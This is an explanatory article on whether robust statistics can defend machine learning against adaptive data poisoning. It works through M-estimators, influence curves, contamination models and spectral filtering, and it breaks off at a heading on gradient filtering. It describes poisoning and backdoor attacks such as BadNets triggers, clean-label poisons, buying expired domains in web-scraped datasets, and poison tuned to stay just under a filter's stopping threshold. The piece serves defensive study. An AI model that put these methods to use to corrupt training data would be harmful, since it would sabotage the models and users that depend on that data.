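# Does classical robust estimation defend machine learning against adaptive data poisoning?

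## What are robust estimation and data poisoning?

Robust estimation is a branch of statistics that designs estimates that a small share of bad data cannot change much. It took shape in the 1960s around ordinary mistakes, such as misread instruments, misplaced decimal points and copying errors. Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone plants bad examples in a system's training data so that the trained system goes wrong in a way that suits the attacker. In both subjects, most of the data are sound, a minority are not, and nothing marks the bad ones. Researchers have therefore looked to robust estimation for a defense against poisoning. But poisoned data, unlike ordinary mistakes, come from an attacker who can study the learner and its defenses before choosing what to plant. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive.

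Two quantities recur in both fields. The contamination share, written ε, is the fraction of the training data that is bad. The poison count is the number of planted examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

### Estimates that bad data cannot drag away

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) begins with five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. The mean is 6.29, and the median, the middle value after sorting, is 6.28. Suppose someone misplaces the decimal point in the fourth reading and writes 63.1. The mean jumps to 17.65, nearly three times any of the correct readings, but the median stays at 6.28 because that is still the middle value. Writing 631 instead would raise the mean to about 131 and leave the median unchanged.

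Such errors are common. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) estimated that 5 to 10% of the values in a typical dataset are wrong, based on industrial, medical and seismographic records. Hampel also reanalyzed a 1905 trial of two sleeping drugs that textbooks had long reprinted as an example of normally distributed data. The largest of the ten differences between the drugs was 4.6 hours of sleep, and the next largest was 2.4. The mean difference was 1.58 hours, while the ten alternatives to the mean that Hampel tried, including the median, gave values between 1.24 and 1.40.

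The mean and the median both belong to a family called M-estimators, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. An M-estimate of the center of a dataset is the value $\hat\theta$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i-\hat\theta)=0.$$

The statistician chooses the function ψ (psi), which turns each point's signed distance u from the estimate into a pull on the estimate. The estimate is the value at which the pulls sum to zero. With ψ(u) = u, every point pulls in proportion to its distance, and the estimate is the mean. With ψ(u) = sign(u), every point pulls equally hard, so the estimate has as many points above it as below, which makes it the median. Huber's own ψ equals u up to a distance k and stays at ±k beyond it, so nearby points act as they do in a mean and distant points as they do in a median.

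In practice, practitioners first divide each distance by a robust measure of spread, so that k is measured roughly in standard deviations. Rousseeuw and Hubert use the median distance from the median, rescaled to match the standard deviation on normal data. For the five readings, this is 0.044 with or without the slip. With k = 1.5, the reading of 63.1 has no more influence than a reading 0.067 above the estimate. The Huber estimate is 6.30, compared with 6.29 on the clean data.

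Hampel's main tool for comparing estimators is the influence curve, the rate at which an estimate moves when an infinitesimal share of data lands at a given point x. Write T(F) for the value that the estimator gives on a distribution F, and $\delta_x$ for a distribution with all its mass at x. Then

$$IC(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

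Mixing in the bad point changes the mean from μ to (1−ε)μ + εx, a shift of ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence curve, x − μ, which grows in size without limit as x moves away from μ.

For M-estimators in general the derivation takes one more step. Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the estimate on the contaminated distribution, which solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_F[\psi(X-T_\varepsilon)]+\varepsilon\,\psi(x-T_\varepsilon)=0.$$

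Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The term $E_F[\psi(X-T)]$ drops out, because T solves the clean equation, and the rest rearranges to

$$IC(x)=\frac{\psi\big(x-T(F)\big)}{E_F\big[\psi'(X-T(F))\big]}.$$

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) gives the same formula for a more general ψ. The sign function has no useful derivative, so for the median the denominator is the rate at which the average pull falls as the estimate rises. The denominator depends only on the clean distribution, so the influence curve is ψ, evaluated at the bad point, times a constant. The choice of ψ therefore determines how much a bad point can move the estimate.

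Gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence curve over all points x. On standard normal data, the mean's sensitivity is infinite. For Huber's ψ, the sensitivity is k divided by the share of clean points within k of the center, or 1.5/0.866 ≈ 1.73 when k = 1.5. The median's sensitivity is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25, and a theorem in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2015) shows that no other location M-estimate has a lower one.

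*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives a version for finite samples, which is the shift in the estimate when one point is added in the worst place, multiplied by the new sample size. A sixth reading, however large, moves the median of the five clean readings from 6.28 to 6.295, so the median's sensitivity on this sample is 6 × 0.015 = 0.09.

The breakdown point is a cruder measure. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, define it as the smallest fraction m/n of a sample of n points that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one point is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. Moving the median of five readings arbitrarily far takes three replacements. One half is the highest breakdown point one can expect, because beyond it the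 bad points are the majority. For a one-dimensional center, an M-estimator with any bounded ψ reaches one half, while one with an unbounded ψ has a breakdown point of zero in large samples, as *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) also records.

| | Mean | Median | Huber's ψ, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ(u) | u | sign(u) | u, held at ±1.5 beyond the threshold |
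| Five clean readings | 6.29 | 6.28 | 6.29 |
| Same readings with 63.1 | 17.65 | 6.28 | 6.30 |
| Gross-error sensitivity, standard normal data | unbounded | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| Breakdown point, large samples | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Efficiency on clean normal data | 100% | 64% | about 95% |

The last row shows the precision lost in exchange for protection. In large samples, the variance of an M-estimate is proportional to the average square of its influence curve. That average is 1.57 for the median and 1 for the mean, so the median needs about 57% more clean data for the same precision. Huber's ψ became the standard compromise because it is bounded and loses very little precision.

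Gross-error sensitivity and the breakdown point can give different impressions of the same estimator. For a small contamination share ε, the worst possible shift in the estimate is approximately ε times the sensitivity. With 1% bad data, that is about 0.0125 standard deviations for the median of normal data. The breakdown point is the contamination share at which the error can become unlimited, but an estimate can be badly wrong well below that share. If 45% of the data are bad and all lie far to one side, the median of otherwise standard normal data is about 1.3 standard deviations from the truth, even though 45% is below the median's breakdown point.

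### Attacks through the training data

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples before or during training. Tampering with the inputs to a finished model is a separate attack, called evasion. NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

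Attackers can often get access to training data easily. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders accept data from strangers. Anyone can put corrupted material on the web and wait for a scraper to collect it. Users can send examples directly to a service that learns from them, such as a spam filter or a recommendation system that uses product ratings. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, each participant controls the data and labels on their own device and the updates it sends back.

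Scraping training data from the web lets an attacker poison many examples with little effort. Some very large image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what the next download fetches from it. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M this way. That share is tiny, but it comes to about 40,000 poisoned images out of 400 million.

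Attackers also differ in how much they may change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates adversaries who can only alter the features or labels of existing examples within set limits from those who can replace examples outright. The breakdown point assumes outright replacement, so in this respect the classical theory already gives the adversary a lot of power.

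What the attacker knows is a further variable. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model architecture and the training settings, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture but not the learned parameters, or hold data that resemble the training set, and they commonly build their poisons against a substitute model and count on the effect carrying over. NIST's white-box category also takes in adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows which protections are in place. A defense-aware attacker, in that sense, designs poisons knowing both the learner and the defense in use. (Whether the attacker also sees the particular sample before corrupting it makes a difference to the theory.)

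Poisoning attacks have different goals. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, raises the model's overall error. For example, attackers can fill spam with words from ordinary mail so that the spam filter SpamBayes, once retrained on those messages, blocks legitimate mail. A targeted attack changes the model's output on chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, the Venomave attack makes a speech recognizer misidentify a specific digit when a specific person says it.

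*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that falls between these and aims to raise error on one group of inputs. An attacker might add mislabeled records that share a few chosen features, so that the model misjudges new cases with those features. The attacker need not know those cases in advance because, as *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains, the attack targets a distribution, not a list of points.

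A backdoor attack plants behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration by Gu and colleagues, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigns images with the patch to that class. A successful backdoor doesn't change accuracy on images without the patch, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal it.

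In clean-label poisoning, each planted example carries a label that looks correct to a human. Attackers can combine this restriction with any of these goals. In an attack by Shafahi and colleagues, described by Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker alters images of one class so that they look unchanged, but a neural network represents them internally almost the same way as a chosen target image. After training on them, the network assigns the target to the wrong class. The restriction suits settings where an outsider supplies the data and someone else labels it. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared database, and antivirus tools label them.

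### Why bounded influence looks like a defense

Most trained models are M-estimates in a wider sense. Training usually chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss over the examples, and Marusic and colleagues define an M-estimator as such a minimizer, with ψ equal to the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The influence formula still applies, with a matrix replacing the single number in the denominator. A training example therefore affects the model through its gradient, and if the gradient is bounded, so is the example's influence, at least while the contamination share is small.

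That bound holds no matter who placed the point or why, because gross-error sensitivity is a maximum over all possible positions, including the worst one an attacker could choose. This is the main reason to expect a theory developed for accidental errors to work against deliberate attacks. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, list data poisoning and contaminated biological data among the applications that have created a pressing need for efficient robust estimators. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) is even closer to an attacker's point of view because it measures how far an estimate can shift when someone changes a fixed share of the sample in the worst possible way.

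Robust estimators also resist small amounts of poisoning well, at least when estimating a single average. An attacker must control half the data to move a median or a Huber estimate arbitrarily far, and one who buys expired domains controls only 0.01%. Multiplied by the sensitivity of 1.73, that share moves a Huber estimate by less than 0.0002 standard deviations, but it could move an ordinary mean any distance.

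## Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data?

An attacker who can read a dataset before corrupting it has options that a blind attacker lacks, such as deleting the honest records that matter most or shaping false records around the honest ones. The influence curve covers neither, because it describes bad points added to a fixed clean distribution. Researchers have therefore defined several models of contamination, which differ in what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows, and have worked out how much each added power helps the attacker.

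### Huber, oblivious and strong contamination

The oldest of these models is Huber's. In Huber contamination, every data point comes independently from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,$$

where P is the clean distribution and Q is a distribution that the adversary chooses. Each point is honest with probability 1−ε and bad with probability ε. The adversary can add bad points but cannot pick out honest ones to remove.

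Statisticians developed this model with ordinary mistakes in mind, but it also covers deliberate errors. Q can be any distribution, and the adversary may choose it knowing both P and the estimator. Gross-error sensitivity similarly allows for the worst placement of a bad point.

In oblivious contamination, the adversary replaces P with any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε of it, and the analyst receives independent draws from P′. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give any event. It also equals the smallest share of draws from one distribution that would have to change to turn them into draws from the other. The adversary can remove some honest data from one region and add bad data in another, but must choose P′ before the sample is drawn.

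Strong contamination removes that last restriction. As Diakonikolas and Kane define it, n points are drawn from P, and the adversary inspects them and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. This adversary is sample-adaptive, meaning that the corruption can depend on the particular sample. Learning theorists call this model nasty noise when each point is a labeled example.

Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, arrange five models in a hierarchy from Huber's up to strong contamination. A guarantee against the strong adversary also covers the weaker ones. They also point out that the number of bad points in Huber's model is random, so there is always a small chance that they make up half the sample. When the quantity being estimated has no upper limit, this chance is enough to make the average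 error infinite. For this reason, most guarantees in the field hold with high probability rather than on average.

Security researchers call attackers "adaptive" if they know the defense, while statisticians use the word for adversaries who have seen the sample. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) let their oblivious adversary know both the algorithm and the clean distribution, so it lacks only the particular sample. An oblivious adversary can therefore be adaptive in the security sense.

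### What each adversary can do to a median

Take standard normal data, whose true median is 0, and a contamination share of 5%. Under Huber contamination, the adversary does best to put all of Q far to one side, say the right. Honest points then make up 95% of the data and are the only ones near the center. If Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m, the new median solves

$$0.95\,\Phi(m)=0.5,$$

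so Φ(m) = 0.526 and m ≈ 0.066.

An oblivious adversary with a total variation budget of 5% can also remove probability from the left. Moving 5% of the probability from the far left to the far right lowers the share of data below m to Φ(m) − 0.05, so the median solves Φ(m) = 0.55, which gives m ≈ 0.126. A strong adversary who replaces the lowest 5% of a large sample with huge values also moves the median to about 0.126.

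The shift nearly doubles because the adversary can now delete data. Seeing the data adds nothing further in a large sample, but it adds a little in smaller ones. The median of 10,000 clean points typically misses the truth by about 0.01 by chance. A strong adversary can see the direction of that error and push further the same way, while an oblivious adversary has to guess. This raises the average damage from about 0.126 to about 0.136. The survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the error is the sum of a chance term that shrinks as the sample grows and a contamination term that does not.

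No estimator can do better than the median here, by a general argument that Diakonikolas and Kane give. For example, two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.132 overlap so much that a Huber adversary with a 5% share can choose a contaminating distribution Q for each that makes the two mixtures identical. Even with unlimited data, an analyst could not tell which mean is the true one, and any estimate misses one of them by at least 0.066. For total variation, the same argument gives a minimum error of 0.126.

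Under all three models, the adversary can move the mean without limit if the data can take any value, but the mean may be adequate when the possible values are bounded. In an opinion poll of n people with a fixed list of candidates, one false answer changes a candidate's share by at most 1/n. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that, for data of this kind, the mean achieves the best possible rate of error even under strong contamination.

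### When the two kinds of adversary are equivalent

Some algorithms are much more fragile than the median once the adversary has seen the sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) give a toy example in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. Someone tosses a fair coin many times and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1 time in 100. An oblivious adversary who slightly biases the coin barely changes that chance. An adversary who sees the tosses can always force a yes by changing at most 50 of them.

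A more practical case is the Lasso, a form of regression that selects features by setting most coefficients to zero. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a feature selection problem that stays secure, with high probability, against an adversary who has not seen the data, because that adversary cannot tell the irrelevant features apart. An adversary who has seen the data can search for an "unstable" feature, one that this particular sample leaves open to manipulation, and target it with poisoned data.

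As a simple remedy, Blanc and colleagues proposed collecting more data than the algorithm needs and running the algorithm on a random subset. In the coin example, the adversary can fix the total number of heads but not the number in a subset that the analyst has yet to pick. They proved that the remedy works against adversaries who only add points, which covers the Lasso attack, and conjectured that it works in general. They also showed that statistical query algorithms don't need the remedy. These algorithms use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of points below some value, which is enough to find a median. As far as they knew, every algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise was of this kind.

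Blanc and Valiant (2026) proved the general case in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Suppose an algorithm A takes n points. The analyst collects a larger sample of m points, the sample-adaptive adversary corrupts it, and the analyst runs A on n of the resulting points chosen at random. For any yes-or-no property of the output, such as "the estimate is off by more than 0.2", if m is large enough, the highest probability with which the sample-adaptive adversary can cause it is within a small tolerance τ of what an oblivious adversary could achieve against A run directly on n points. This holds whether the adversaries add, delete, relabel or replace points, as long as both have the same kind of power and the same budget.

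One half of the proof is straightforward, because an adversary who sees the sample can imitate one who does not. The other half is harder, because some sample-adaptive adversaries cannot be imitated by any single oblivious one. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the adversary may change half of them. A sample-adaptive adversary can change the less common side into the more common one, so that the tosses are all heads or all tails with equal probability. Any two tosses in this sample match, but heads and tails are still equally likely. An oblivious adversary can only produce independent tosses of a single coin, and these always match only if the coin always lands on the same side.

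An oblivious adversary can do this by first flipping a private coin, then committing to "always heads" or "always tails" according to the result. The coin gives the adversary no extra power, because for any given property at least one of the two fixed plans does at least as well as their average. So it is enough to show that every sample-adaptive adversary can be imitated by some random mixture of oblivious plans.

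To find the mixture in general, Blanc and Valiant imagine revealing the values of k points in the corrupted sample. By a result that originated in statistical physics, the pinning lemma, a small random group of the other points then behaves almost as if its members were independent. Each set of revealed values thus corresponds to one oblivious plan. Let K be the number of values to which the adversary may change any one point. Ignoring constants, the remaining dependence contributes an error of

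$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{k}}.$$

Revealing more points reduces this error but splits the possibilities into rarer cases, and in a rare case the data may look like nothing that an oblivious adversary could produce within the budget. That second error is about

$$n\sqrt{\frac{k\ln K}{m}}.$$

Keeping the first error below τ takes k ≈ n² ln K/τ² revealed points. Keeping the second below τ then takes m ≈ n²k ln K/τ² points in all. Substituting one into the other gives the sample size in the theorem,

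$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln K)^2}{\tau^4}\right).$$

This is polynomial in n, which is what theorists mean when they call the two adversaries equivalent, but it is enormous in practice. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 points, a tolerance of 0.1 and an adversary who can only delete points (K = 2), the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ points, leaving out the constant. If the adversary can replace color images of 224 by 224 pixels with any others, it gives about 7 × 10²⁷. The theorem supports subsampling in principle, but does not show that drawing a random tenth of an ordinary dataset would protect against an adversary.

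### Tasks on which seeing the data helps

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many distinct values a uniform distribution has. An analyst can do this from few draws by counting repeats. With a million equally likely values, 10,000 draws contain about 50 repeated pairs, and with half a million values they contain about 100. An oblivious adversary cannot know which values will repeat. A sample-adaptive adversary who may delete 2% of the draws, or 200 of them, can remove the repeats and make the two cases look alike. Against this adversary, the analyst needs a number of draws close to the number of possible values, instead of its square root.

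Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a much more standard problem, Gaussian mean testing. The data come from a normal distribution in d dimensions with unit variance in every direction, and the analyst must decide whether its mean is zero or at least α away from zero. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the sample needed against a sample-adaptive adversary is

$$\max\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\right),$$

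and against an oblivious one it is the largest of three quantities: $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$, $d\varepsilon^3/\alpha^4$, and whichever is smaller of $(d\varepsilon/\alpha^4)^{2/3}$ and $d\varepsilon/\alpha^2$.

With d = 100 million, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these come to 100 million and 4.6 million. The advantage is easiest to see in the simplest test, which adds up all the points and checks whether their sum is longer than chance would make it. An adversary who has seen the honest points can lengthen their sum by planting vectors that point along it, whereas vectors planted without seeing those points go in unrelated directions. The gap remains even if the sample-adaptive adversary is only allowed to add points.

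There are two reasons not to give this gap much weight. It disappears when the task is to estimate the mean to within α, which takes about d/α² points against either adversary. (The effect of dimension on practical estimators is a separate difficulty.) It also seems to disappear for tests that run in a reasonable time. Canonne and colleagues found a fast test that matches the sample-adaptive figure, and gave strong evidence that no fast test can use fewer points, even against an oblivious adversary.

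Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defense wherever oblivious adversaries are weaker than adaptive ones. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data are not much more robust than public data. For estimation, the evidence favors Blanc and Valiant. For testing, secrecy does reduce the amount of data needed, but so far only with tests that take too long to run.

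The equivalence can fail completely when a data point can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that an analyst can learn when an oblivious adversary adds points, but cannot learn from any amount of data when a sample-adaptive adversary adds them. Learning here means getting within a constant multiple of the contamination share, plus an error that shrinks with more data. In their proof, the adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of another distribution, so nobody can reliably tell the two samples apart.

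The result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's sample size grows with ln K, and K is infinite here. Blanc and Valiant cite the result in the October 2026 version of their paper. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived", and any example stored on a computer has a finite number of bits. The construction still proves that the sample size must depend in some way on the number of possible values.

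In other problems, seeing the sample barely helps the adversary. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. The classical robust test scores each point by how strongly it favors one distribution, clips the scores to a fixed range and adds them up. If the range has width Δ, replacing εn of the n points changes the total by at most εnΔ, whether or not the adversary saw the sample. For any small δ, resisting a sample-adaptive adversary who corrupts a share ε of the points takes at most a constant factor more samples than resisting an oblivious one who corrupts a share (1+δ)ε.

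Misjudging the contamination share, ε, is a more serious danger in this problem. Vallinayagam and colleagues found pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in ε multiplies the data needed to tell them apart many times over. A test tuned to a share slightly too low can end up no better than guessing, however large the sample.

### What the theorem does not give

The equivalence is between adversaries with the same kind of power, and being able to delete examples can matter far more than seeing the sample. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models in which an algorithm learns to label examples. Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, while under nasty noise the adversary picks them.

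If the algorithm has to work for every distribution of examples, any problem that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise is also solvable under nasty noise, with some loss of accuracy. If the distribution is fixed, the noise rates that fast algorithms can tolerate in the two models may differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any number r there is a problem that a fast algorithm solves despite malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. Blanc and Valiant show that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination, and nasty noise to oblivious contamination within total variation distance. The gap must therefore come from the adversary's choice of which honest examples to destroy.

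The theorem also transfers only guarantees that an algorithm already has. If A tolerates 5% oblivious contamination, then A on a random subsample tolerates 5% strong contamination. But an oblivious adversary can move the mean any distance, and subsampling does not prevent this. Ordinary neural network training has no general proof of robustness against an oblivious adversary, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Many practical attacks, including BadNets, do not even require the adversary to see the other data.

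### Small changes to every point

All these models limit how many points the adversary can corrupt, but not how much each corrupted point can change. In Lai and Bayraktar's model, the attacker sees the whole dataset and may alter every point, but only slightly, as someone with access to a database might do to avoid being noticed. In one version, the root mean square of the changes can be at most η. The adversarial influence function is the largest shift in the estimate that the attacker can cause, divided by η, as η goes to zero.

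For an M-estimate of a center, a small change Δᵢ to point i moves the estimate by

$$\frac{\sum_i\psi'(u_i)\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i\psi'(u_i)},$$

where uᵢ is the point's distance from the estimate. The attacker does best to spread the changes in proportion to ψ′(uᵢ). In a large sample, this gives an adversarial influence of

$$\frac{\sqrt{E[\psi'(U)^2]}}{\big|E[\psi'(U)]\big|},$$

where U is the distance of a random clean point from the center. This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 when ψ′ is constant, which is the case for the mean. The estimator with the worst resistance to a few wild points thus has the best resistance to many tiny changes. For Huber's ψ, the ratio is 1/√β, where β is the share of points within the threshold k. With k = 1.5 on normal data, that is 1.07.

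The median does badly by this measure, because the attacker can concentrate the changes on the middle points. In the sample 6.25, 6.27, 6.28, 6.31 and 6.34, a root-mean-square change of 0.001 lets the attacker move the mean by 0.001. The same root-mean-square change, applied only to the middle reading, moves the median √5 times as far. For a larger sample with an odd number of points n, the factor is √n.

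Lai and Bayraktar note that their measure describes only vanishingly small changes, and that for larger ones the attacker must also move neighboring points. Even so, the median remains the weaker estimator. To raise the median of a large standard normal sample to a small value t, the attacker must push every point between 0 and t up to t, which takes a mean squared change of about 0.133t³. Setting this equal to η² with η = 0.01 gives t ≈ 0.09.

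| Standard normal data, large sample | Mean | Median | Huber's ψ, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift when a strong adversary replaces 5% of the points | unlimited | 0.126 | 0.174 |
| Shift from changes with a root mean square of 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.011 |

Huber's estimate gives up a little robustness to replaced points and gains much more robustness to small changes. Lai and Bayraktar looked for the best such compromise by minimizing the adversarial influence while keeping gross-error sensitivity below a chosen limit. The optimal ψ rises through the bulk of the data and is flat in the tails, much like Huber's. For example, for exponentially distributed data and a limit of 3, it rises from −1 at the lower end of the data to 3 at a distance of 4.8, then stays at 3. As the limit on sensitivity loosens, the adversarial influence falls toward 1, the value for the mean.

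## Do robust estimators hold up in many dimensions?

The median and the Huber estimate work well for estimating a single number from partly corrupted data. A machine learning model has thousands or billions of parameters, and each training example affects all of them. Taking a separate median for every parameter still leaves a small error in each, and across thousands of parameters these add up to a large one.

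### How small errors add up

Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution in d = 10,000 dimensions, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The sample is so large that chance errors are negligible, and an adversary adds points until they make up 5% of the data. In one dimension, this adversary can move the median by 0.066.

The coordinatewise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The adversary can shift all 10,000 medians at once by placing every bad point at (1, 1, …, 1). Since 1 lies above the median in every coordinate, each median moves up by the full 0.066. By Pythagoras, the total error is 0.066 × √10,000, or 6.6 standard deviations. In general, the worst-case error grows in proportion to ε√d.

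Nobody could identify the poisoned points by checking them one at a time. A clean point's squared distance from the center is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so almost all clean points lie between 98 and 102 units from the center. The poisoned points, at (1, 1, …, 1), are exactly 100 units out, and none of their coordinates is unusual. But because they all lie in the same direction and make up 5% of the data, they shift the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

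So the coordinatewise median does worse than the ordinary mean here. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does only slightly better. Every data point pulls on it with the same strength, and the poisoned points all pull in one direction. Most clean points lie in directions nearly perpendicular to the poison's pull, so when the estimate has moved a distance t, they pull it back with an average strength of only about t/100. The pulls balance when 0.95 × t/100 = 0.05, which gives t ≈ 5.3.

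Unlike the mean, both medians cap the damage from far-off points. But discarding every point more than 110 units out and then taking the mean also limits the damage, to a shift of about 5.5. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, saw the same pattern in 500 dimensions. When they put a tight cluster of bad points at the distance of a typical clean point, the coordinatewise and geometric medians both seemed to do worse than the plain mean at high contamination.

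### A median that works but takes too long

John Tukey proposed a better generalization of the median in 1975. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through the point can leave on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. It is therefore central in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. In the example, with unlimited data, the deepest points lie within about 0.13 of the true mean. Apart from the sampling error that any estimate has, the general error bound is proportional to ε and does not depend on d.

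The difficulty is that there are infinitely many directions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an approximate version that takes a one-dimensional median along each direction in a fine grid and combines the results, but the number of directions needed is exponential in d. When d is 10,000, even 2^d has more than 3,000 digits. Finding the exact Tukey median is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every dataset unless P = NP.

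Until 2016, every known method either took exponential time or had an error that grew with a power of the dimension d. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* quotes Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that a practical method should cope with a regression on a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns, a requirement that seemed to exclude all the recent proposals. In 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala found a fast estimator whose error grows only with √log d, and Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart found one whose error does not grow with d.

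### Finding the poison by its variance

The second group's idea was to look for the poison's combined effect, since a single bad point may look perfectly normal. Take the direction from the center to (1, 1, …, 1). Along it, the clean points scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, while the poison sits at 100. The variance of the mixture along that line is

$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 0.95\times 100^2\approx 476.$$

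The first term is the scatter of the clean points, and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. Without poison, the variance would be 1.

The adversary cannot shift the mean without leaving this trace. To shift it by s with a share ε of the data, the adversary must place the bad points on average s/ε away in the direction of the shift, which adds about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if the variance exceeds its normal value by no more than λ in any direction, the poison can have shifted the mean by at most about √(ελ). Poison scattered in random directions leaves no such trace, but it barely shifts the mean. For example, 200,000 bad points among four million, each placed 100 units out in a random direction, would shift it by only about 0.01.

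A spectral filter turns this into a procedure:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records the variance of the data in every direction.
2. Find the matrix's top eigenvector, the direction in which the variance is largest, and its eigenvalue, the variance in that direction.
3. If the eigenvalue is close to what clean data would give, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector.
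5. Remove high-scoring points and go back to the first step.

In the example, the mean is at 5 along the suspicious direction, so each bad point scores 95² = 9,025, while clean points score 26 on average. The bad points make up 5% of the data but 95% of the total score.

One way to remove points is to draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score and delete every point above it, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. This may delete some clean points too, but as long as the bad points account for at least half of the total score, the filter removes at least as many bad points as clean ones on average. With four million points, the highest clean score in the example would be about 100, so the first round would remove all the bad points and no clean ones about 99% of the time. The variance would then fall to about 1, and the filter would stop.

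A cleverer adversary would place the poison closer to the true mean, keeping the variance just under the stopping threshold. The 2016 group's code stops filtering when the variance falls to 1 + 3ε ln(1/ε), which is 1.45 for ε = 0.05. The poison can therefore add almost 0.45 to the variance and shift the mean by roughly √(0.05 × 0.45) = 0.15, compared with 5 without filtering.

### What the filter guarantees

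How small the error gets depends on what the analyst knows about the clean data. If they are normal with a known covariance, the analyst can rescale them to have a variance of 1 in every direction. Then a fast filter estimates the mean to within a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

which is 0.087 in the example before the constant. This holds even under strong contamination, provided that ε is below some small constant and the sample has about d/ε² points, or four million here. The best possible error is proportional to ε, but Diakonikolas and Kane report a proof that fast statistical query algorithms cannot remove the extra logarithmic factor under strong contamination.

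If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the guarantee weakens to a constant times σ√ε. In the example, σ√ε is 0.22σ, and the guarantee requires about d/ε points, or 200,000, leaving out logarithmic factors. No method can beat this rate, because honest data may contain rare, extreme values. For example, 5% of honest points might lie 4.5σ from the rest, which would move the true mean by 0.22σ without breaking the variance limit. An adversary could plant the same 5% in data that had none, and no method could tell the two cases apart.

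| Estimator | Error on the example poison | Worst error, unlimited normal data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | unlimited | very fast |
| Coordinatewise median | 6.6 | grows as ε√d | fast |
| Geometric median | 5.3 | grows as ε√d | fast |
| Tukey median | at most 0.13 | grows as ε | NP-hard |
| Spectral filter | about 0 | grows as ε√log(1/ε) | polynomial time |

### SEVER: filtering gradients

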